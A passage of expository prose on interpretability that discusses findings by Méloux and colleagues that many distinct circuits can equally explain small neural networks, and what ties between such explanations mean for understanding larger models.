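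These numbers overstate the difficulty in some respects. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network might do the same calculation twice. A circuit that computes XOR when the rest of the network is removed may also contribute little when the whole network is running. They suggest that an explanation should account for the parts it leaves out. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so apart from some added noise, there are no new cases on which one correct algorithm could predict better than another.

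A richer task should therefore leave fewer possible explanations, and experiments give this some support. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose to four, with no clear further decline beyond that.

If several algorithms still pass, they may make different predictions about some further case, as the two algorithms for the ball-catching hand did once an experimenter altered the stored value. Another experiment is then needed to choose between them. If they make the same predictions for every possible intervention, input and course of training, choosing between them makes no difference to what we can predict. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions.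 Physicists who use either one still know far more than someone with a table of past positions, so a tie between two algorithms does not reduce them both to relabelling, but only removes the grounds for saying that the agent uses one and not the other.

Nobody knows how often such ties would occur in large models, where an exhaustive search is impossible. Méloux and colleagues examined the last layers of a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits that each performed those layers' function perfectly. They acknowledge that their networks are toys, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger ones has to show why.
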